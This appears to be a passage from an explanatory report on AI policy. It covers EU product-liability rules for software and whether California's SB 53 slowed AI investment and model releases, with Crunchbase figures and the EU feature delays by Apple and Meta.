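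New EU rules will soon provide some evidence on liability. From 9 December 2026, they treat software as a product, so a person it injures can win compensation without proving that the developer was careless. Suing will be much easier than under the usual American rule. But only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a company whose business collapses after a cyberattack can't use them. They also don't solve Shavell's problem of a developer that could never pay for the harm it caused. Sacks's approach is much better suited to ordinary defects in widely used products than to the disasters that worry Tegmark.

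### Did releases and investment slow?

Investment in AI kept growing. Crunchbase, which tracks startups, counted about $202 billion invested in AI companies in 2025, roughly 75% more than in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026, SB 53's first three months in force, it counted about $242 billion, more than in all of 2025. Much of that went to OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco. In its letter, a16z had warned that SB 1047 would push companies out of California. That bill never took effect, so nobody can test the warning directly, but a milder law on the same subject did not push them out.

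Companies also kept releasing models. The only American models the government is known to have held back in 2026 were the ones it restricted in June, without using any of the state laws. Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models in November. At the end of that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved. No law required this, and it will slow releases more than SB 53 has.

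These figures can rule out a collapse but not a small effect. If SB 53 had reduced investment by 2% in a year when it was growing by 75%, the drop would have been hard to detect. There is also no good comparison group, because every leading American developer sells its models in California. A better test would be whether any developers with revenue close to $500 million limit their growth to avoid the heavier duties, as French firms do at 50 employees. Very few AI companies are that size, so the answer may take years.

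European rules have caused clearer delays. In 2024 Apple and Meta both kept new AI features out of the EU for months, and a16z cited this as a warning to California. But Apple blamed a competition law and Meta's main dispute was about personal data, so the laws behind the delays had nothing to do with whether the AI was safe. Both companies began to offer AI features in the EU in the spring of 2025.
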